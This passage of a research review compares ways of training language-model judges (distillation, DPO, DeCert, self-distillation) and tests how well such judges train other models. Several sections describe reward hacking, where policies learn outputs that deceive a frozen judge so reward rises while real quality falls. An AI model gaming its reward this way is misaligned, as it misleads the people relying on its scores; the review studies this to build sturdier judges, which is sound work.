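Some developers adjust imitation so that the verdict counts for more. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write several critiques for each pair and kept those with the right verdict. Their student copied these critiques, with an extra loss on the verdict token:

max(0, γ − log p(right verdict) + log p(wrong verdict))

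This loss reaches zero once the right verdict is e^γ times as likely as the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a verifiable reward, but the student still trains on the teacher's critiques, so exposure bias remains. The 7B judge scored 63.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 23.2% for the model it started from. The main results measure accuracy, and the extra loss rewards a right verdict whether the student bases it on the critique or directly on the answers.

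Preference optimisation goes a step further by also showing the student bad examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judge each item 20 times and sorted the outputs by whether the verdict was right. Their training set has 680,000 pairs of a better and a worse output. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reduces

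L = −log σ(β log [p(J⁺) / p₀(J⁺)] − β log [p(J⁻) / p₀(J⁻)])

Here J⁺ is the better output, J⁻ is the worse one, p₀ is the judge's probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better output gains probability relative to the worse one.

About 15% of the pairs contain only verdicts, because only a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict and the rest dilute the training signal. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that these pairs matter for accuracy even when the judge writes critiques, but the pairs may also teach the judge to reach a verdict without a critique. The 8B judge averaged 80.9 on seven sets of comparisons, against 76.8 for GPT-4o, though on most sets the paper reports each judge's better result from the two answer orders. The paper also reports that the critiques are factual and useful,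 which is relevant to their soundness. But in training, a correct verdict still counted as a better output even if it was a guess supported by bad reasons.

### Pairs that differ only in the critique

Sun and colleagues closed that gap with a method called DeCert. For each comparison, they collected three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, then scored every critique from 0 to 1 on the three checks described earlier (soundness, coverage and support for the verdict). For soundness, a conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it rests on. For coverage, another model lists the important issues without seeing any critique.

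The support check gives each criterion a weight and a value between −1 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). It then assumes the worst about every criterion that the critique leaves open. For general requests, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Critique 1 in the earlier example says only that A keeps to the word limit and B breaks it. That settles the second criterion in A's favour and leaves the others open, so the margin and the score are

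margin = 0.30 − (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15) = −0.40

score = (1 + margin) / 2 = 0.30

If the critique added that the summaries are equally correct and complete and that B is clearer, the margin would be 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 and the score 0.575. The critique would score higher even if those extra points had not affected the decision. The check may therefore give thorough critiques higher scores than brief ones that give only the real reason.

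The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three checks' scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Of the two critiques about the travel time of light, the good one scored 0.98 overall and the flawed one 0.49. The three checks also detect different faults. When the researchers reversed a verdict and left its critique unchanged, the support check detected the mismatch in 95.5% of cases and the soundness check in 1%.

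If some of the eight verdicts are wrong, DeCert pairs the best judgment with the worst, and a right verdict always outranks a wrong one. If all eight are right, DeCert pairs the best critique with the worst, provided their scores differ by more than 0.25. GRPO would learn nothing from these cases, which supply about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs.

The judge first imitates the best-scoring judgments and then trains on the pairs with DPO. On HelpSteer3, imitation raised the share of comparisons that Llama 3.1 8B got right in both answer orders from 45.2% to 54.1%, and DPO raised it to 60.0%. Imitation barely helped Qwen3-8B (53.6% to 53.8%), perhaps because it had written many of the examples itself, but DPO raised its share to 62.9%.

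Sun and colleagues also trained versions on the same source data using only the correctness of the verdicts.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, DeCert | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The gains on JudgeBench amount to only about a dozen pairs each, but all four comparisons show an improvement. Part of it may come from having more training pairs, regardless of their content. The pairs that differ only in the critique have a clearer effect on the judge's reasons. They account for most of the rise in the score for matching human reasons mentioned earlier, which reached only 0.221 without them. The rate of conclusions that did not follow from the stated evidence fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. DeCert thus has better evidence on soundness than the other methods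 in this section.

Its effect on causal reliance is untested, but the DPO loss gives some reason for optimism. The probability of a judgment is the probability of its critique times the probability of the verdict given that critique. When both judgments in a pair pick A, training can lower the loss by making A more likely after the good critique and less likely after the bad one. This directly pushes the verdict to depend on the critique, though the push may be weak because the verdict is one token among hundreds.

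### Supervising the choice of criteria

Outcome rewards treat every token in an output alike, including the few where the judge chooses its criteria. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds supervision at those points. The student writes a critique, and the teacher is the same model with a person's one- or two-sentence explanation of the preference added to its prompt. As in on-policy distillation, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In a sample of critiques, passages that name or define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between student and teacher.

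The human explanation can affect the teacher in two ways, which the researchers separate by the change in entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is:

ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

If ΔH is positive, the explanation has made the teacher more certain. In one example, a person had called an answer "difficult to read", and the teacher put nearly all its probability on readability as the next criterion. If ΔH is negative, the explanation has made the teacher less certain. In another example, a user had wanted a description in one or two sentences. The student was about to name completeness, while the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as precision, focus and adherence.

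Hong and colleagues argue that the student memorises a particular word from the first kind of signal and learns what the criterion means from the second. They therefore train only on the 30% of positions with the lowest ΔH in each output. The table gives accuracy for a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Reward for verdicts | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, selected positions |
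|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The method helps when the choice of criteria is open, but not on these mathematics questions, where correctness is the obvious criterion. The choice of positions to train on also matters, since training on a random 30% of them gave an average of 79.6%. When the judges picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing, another model chose that piece over a reference answer 63.2% of the time for judges trained with the new method and 55.6% for judges trained with the verdict reward.

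The comparison with the verdict reward isn't quite fair, because only self-distillation used the human explanations. A closer comparison is with the 30B judge that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained with their combined reward, which used human explanations from the same dataset. That judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, against 87.8% for the new one, so most of the advantage may come from the explanations rather than from how the student learns from them.

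Hong and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety of criteria, which was greater with selected positions than with all of them. They did not check whether the critiques were sound or whether the verdicts depended on the criteria named. Because the teacher has read why people preferred one answer, the student may learn to override its own critique at the verdict token if that token is among the selected positions. This is the same risk described for the speech judge. An experimenter could easily test whether the verdict depends on the criteria by replacing "keeps to the word limit" with "easy to scan" in the judge's critique of the two summaries and seeing whether the judge switches to the bulleted summary.

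## Does the difference matter when the judge trains another model?

Most of the experiments so far scored judges on fixed sets of answers. Developers also use judges to train other models, and a judge that does well on a fixed set can do badly in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a request. The judge scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Usually the update uses only the judge's verdicts, so a poor critique can harm the policy only if it leads to a wrong verdict, or if whatever makes the critique poor also makes the verdict wrong.

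### What a fixed test misses

Suppose a judge always picks the better summary, except that it overrates bulleted summaries that break the word limit. If this makes it choose wrongly in only 3% of the test pairs, it scores 97%. A policy then trains on the judge's scores. It writes eight summaries of an article, and one is bulleted and too long. The judge scores that one highest, so the update makes bullets and excess length more likely. After a few hundred updates, most of the policy's summaries have both, and the judge overrates most of them, although the judge itself hasn't changed. The policy's reward rises while its summaries get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

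A test score shows how many errors a judge makes, but training also depends on where those errors lie and whether the policy can find them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) make this point about judges of creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures the problem by keeping the judge frozen while the policy trains and treating a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones as reward hacking. The judge is deliberately the weaker model. It answers about 66% of the questions correctly by itself, and the policy soon does better, so the judge has to assess answers it often couldn't have produced.

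Choosing the best of several finished answers, as judges did in the creative-writing contest run by Hong and colleagues, is a milder test of a judge than training another model. The model that writes the answers isn't trained on the judge's choices, so the judge's mistakes can't change how it writes.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how finely a judge can distinguish between answers from the same policy. In 10 of 16 comparisons in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 trained better policies than judges that answered true or false, though their verdicts were not consistently more accurate. The judges that used the 0-to-10 scale gave fewer answers the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards.

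### Copying the examiner's reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and they treated these scores as correct. It also wrote the reasoning traces that some judges learned to imitate, and it evaluated the trained policies on 1,000 new requests.

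The judges in training were smaller Qwen3 models. Some learned to print only a score. Others reasoned first, and Liu and colleagues trained these either by reinforcement learning alone or by having them copy gpt-oss-120b's traces and scores before the reinforcement learning. If s is the right score and ŝ is the judge's, the reward is

reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

or −1 if the judge gives no valid score. A judge that is off by one point gets 0.99, and one that is off by three gets 0.89.

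The judges trained with both methods seem to have learned mostly by imitation, so they are close to purely distilled judges. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly reduced malformed outputs, such as text that never stopped, from 5–10% of outputs to under 1%.

The judges then trained policies built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 updates. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

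| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | soon fell |
| 4B, copying, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | soon fell |
| 8B, copying, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with a checklist from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | rose, then fell |

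Agreement on the fixed test poorly predicted the results of training. The 14B judge with a checklist had the highest agreement in the table, but gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the policies it trained still fell. The 4B judge that copied traces had almost the lowest agreement, yet the ratings of its policies kept rising. Nearly all the policies ended with close to the maximum score from their own judge.

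Larger score-only judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either. The length of the copied traces mattered more. Liu and colleagues trained three 8B judges on traces averaging about 40, 200 and 980 tokens, and policies did best with the judge trained on the longest ones.

The policies gained slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly, and the quick gains came from outputs that deceived the judges rather than from better answers, so this result is not the clear win for imitation that it appears to be.

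The design also favours distillation because gpt-oss-120b was both the teacher and the final evaluator. A judge that copies its reasoning probably misses the same flaws. If the policy finds a bad output that the student scores highly, the teacher may well score it highly too. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone is more likely to miss flaws that gpt-oss-120b can detect. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the student and teacher simply missed the same flaws. To distinguish these explanations, I would need policies graded by people, or at least by an unrelated model.

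### A different examiner, the opposite result

Raychev and colleagues also used one model both to label the training data and to evaluate the policies, but that model gives a verdict without reasoning. It is a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs.

Smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on this model's labels. Some were fine-tuned to print only the verdict, while others were trained with GRPO and reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges were used to train policies to write stories, the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

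With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961 (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess). The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by update 460. At that point, a policy whose reasoning judge had received no training was rated 542. Some reasoning judges also worked better as trainers when Raychev and colleagues stopped training them before they reached their highest accuracy.

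In both studies, the judges that trained the better-rated policies were also built most like the examiner. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different model as examiner, but the result was inconclusive. The two studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the resemblance may not fully explain the results. Still, neither study can show whether imitation or reinforcement learning produces better judges for training other models.

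One side experiment shows how much the choice of teacher matters. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B judge to copy reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, and it agreed with the examiner on 64.7% of pairs, compared with 60.0% before training and 83.2% after GRPO. They used Qwen3 32B's traces because the examiner writes none, but Qwen3 32B had not learned which stories the examiner prefers. Liu and colleagues' judges, by contrast, copied the examiner itself.

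### Do better reasons train better policies?

Lai and colleagues compared judges rewarded for verdicts alone with judges rewarded only when the critique also named the decisive reason. Each judge trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For every request, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy got a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer and that answer wasn't much longer than the other model's. Otherwise it got −1.

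The table gives the policies' average scores on eight tests. The last two columns split these into four tests of mathematics, science and code and four of instruction-following and conversation.

| Judge that trained the policy | All eight tests | Mathematics, science and code | Instructions and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 53.9 | 64.2 | 43.6 |
| 8B, before training as a judge | 58.1 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
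| 8B, verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.5 | 55.7 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 62.5 | 56.8 |
| 14B, before training as a judge | 59.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 59.4 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 61.7 | 63.4 | 60.0 |

Rewarding judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts improved the policies they trained by 2.1 points with the 8B judge and 2.3 with the 14B judge. All six policies got worse at mathematics, science and code, and the one trained by the 8B verdict-only judge declined most. Training had made that judge's verdicts on RewardBench 2 more accurate, but its policy was no better overall than the one trained using the 8B model before that training.

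RRM, the 32B judge whose critiques most often missed the decisive reason, did much worse. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the untrained 14B model's on all three of Lai and colleagues' test sets. The policy trained with it earned more and more reward, while the policy's scores on the outside tests collapsed.

Lai and colleagues then asked which property of a judge best predicts the quality of its policy. On HelpSteer3, the policy's average score had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of pairs where the judge got both the verdict and the reason right, and 0.366 with the accuracy of the verdict alone. On the other two test sets, the correlations were above 0.92 for verdict and reason together and below 0.39 for verdict accuracy.

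These correlations rest on only seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM. The collapse of RRM's policy accounts for much of the contrast. Without RRM, the paper's scores for the other six give correlations of 0.90 for verdict and reason together and 0.81 for accuracy on HelpSteer3. The six are also not independent, because they are three versions each of two models.

The measure also doesn't predict the effect of verdict-only training. At 14B, that training lowered the share of HelpSteer3 pairs with both parts right from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy improved by 0.3 points. At 8B, the share rose slightly and the policy worsened by 0.5 points. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the near-perfect correlation comes mostly from the larger gaps between RRM at one end and the 14B judge rewarded for reasons at the other.

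Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that rewarding a judge's reasons helps. They trained the same policy for 90 updates with each of two 30B judges, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other also for matching human reasons. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2, the policy's score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1% with the judge also rewarded for reasons. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the score rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, but there the confidence intervals overlap.

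Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain small constraints, such as a required element or a strict word limit, and that a policy can more easily ignore these without penalty when the judge gives only a verdict. This is consistent with the bullets example, where a judge that picks summaries for their bullets is right as long as bullets correlate with quality, but a policy in training soon breaks that correlation. A judge that counts the words should stay more accurate as the policy trains.

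However, better reasons could only have helped the policy by improving the judge's verdicts. The judge rewarded for reasons did give better verdicts, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench against 75.7% for the verdict-only judge. Any other method that raised accuracy on hard pairs might have helped the policy as much.

The benchmark is also a worry because a language model does the scoring. One of the deceptive policies from Liu and colleagues' experiment scored 89.6% on the same creative-writing test. Wang and colleagues trained for far fewer updates, so their policies had less chance to find deceptive outputs, but a high score on this test doesn't prove that the writing is good.

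Both groups' results suggest that rewarding a judge for its reasons works better than rewarding it for verdicts alone. Neither group trained a policy with a purely distilled judge, so their results don't show how one would compare.

### When the verdict comes first

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports that a judge usually trains better policies when it gives its verdict before its critique. If good reasons helped by leading the judge to its verdict, writing the critique first should work better.

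The policies in that study answered medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a checklist, and the judge decided whether the answer met each item. With weights w for the items, the policy's reward was

reward = (sum of w over the items met) / (sum of all positive w)

The judges were general models that the researchers prompted but did not train. The three prompts asked for a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict only. Each of the two judges trained two small policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters), and gpt-oss-120b scored the results on four tests, for a total of 16 comparisons. The table averages each judge's eight comparisons, on a scale where a policy that met every item would score 1.

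| Judge | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

Giving the verdict before the critique was best or tied for best in 12 of the 16 comparisons. These were all eight comparisons with the weaker judge but only four of the eight with gpt-oss-20b, where the averages are practically the same. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. With a 7B judge and a 7B policy, verdict-first beat critique-first by at most 0.009 on three tests and did worse by 0.035 on the fourth.

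The researchers suggest that an inaccurate critique, like the miscount in the earlier example of the two summaries, can mislead a weak judge. If so, the critique does harm because the verdict causally depends on it. That dependence helps a policy only when the critique is sound enough to rely on.

This is consistent with the poor results of the score-only judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Those judges had to sum up a whole answer in one score, over a long training run. A judge deciding whether an answer meets one checklist item has much less to work out in writing.

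The comparison between the last two columns of the table reveals the most about critiques. A critique that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it, so a developer could stop the judge right after the verdict and every reward would be the same. If the small advantage over the verdict-only prompt is real, it must come from the difference in the prompts. Perhaps asking for a critique after the verdict slightly changes the verdicts a judge gives.

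In seven of eight settings, the study's auditor model also rated critiques as supporting the verdict more often when they were written after it. These verdicts could not have relied on the critiques, so a developer who chose judges for agreement between critique and verdict could end up with post-hoc critiques.

Such a critique can still be sound, and someone can check its claims and discard verdicts that lack good support. But a policy trained only on the verdict learns nothing from the critique.

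That changes when the policy reads the critique. In another experiment from the same study, a judge wrote feedback on an answer and the policy used it to revise the answer once, without training. The average score rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, though the judge had the checklist when it chose what to improve. Soundness matters directly here. If the feedback gives the length of a 46-word summary as 64 words, the policy will cut material it should have kept, whether or not the judge's own verdict depended on the count.
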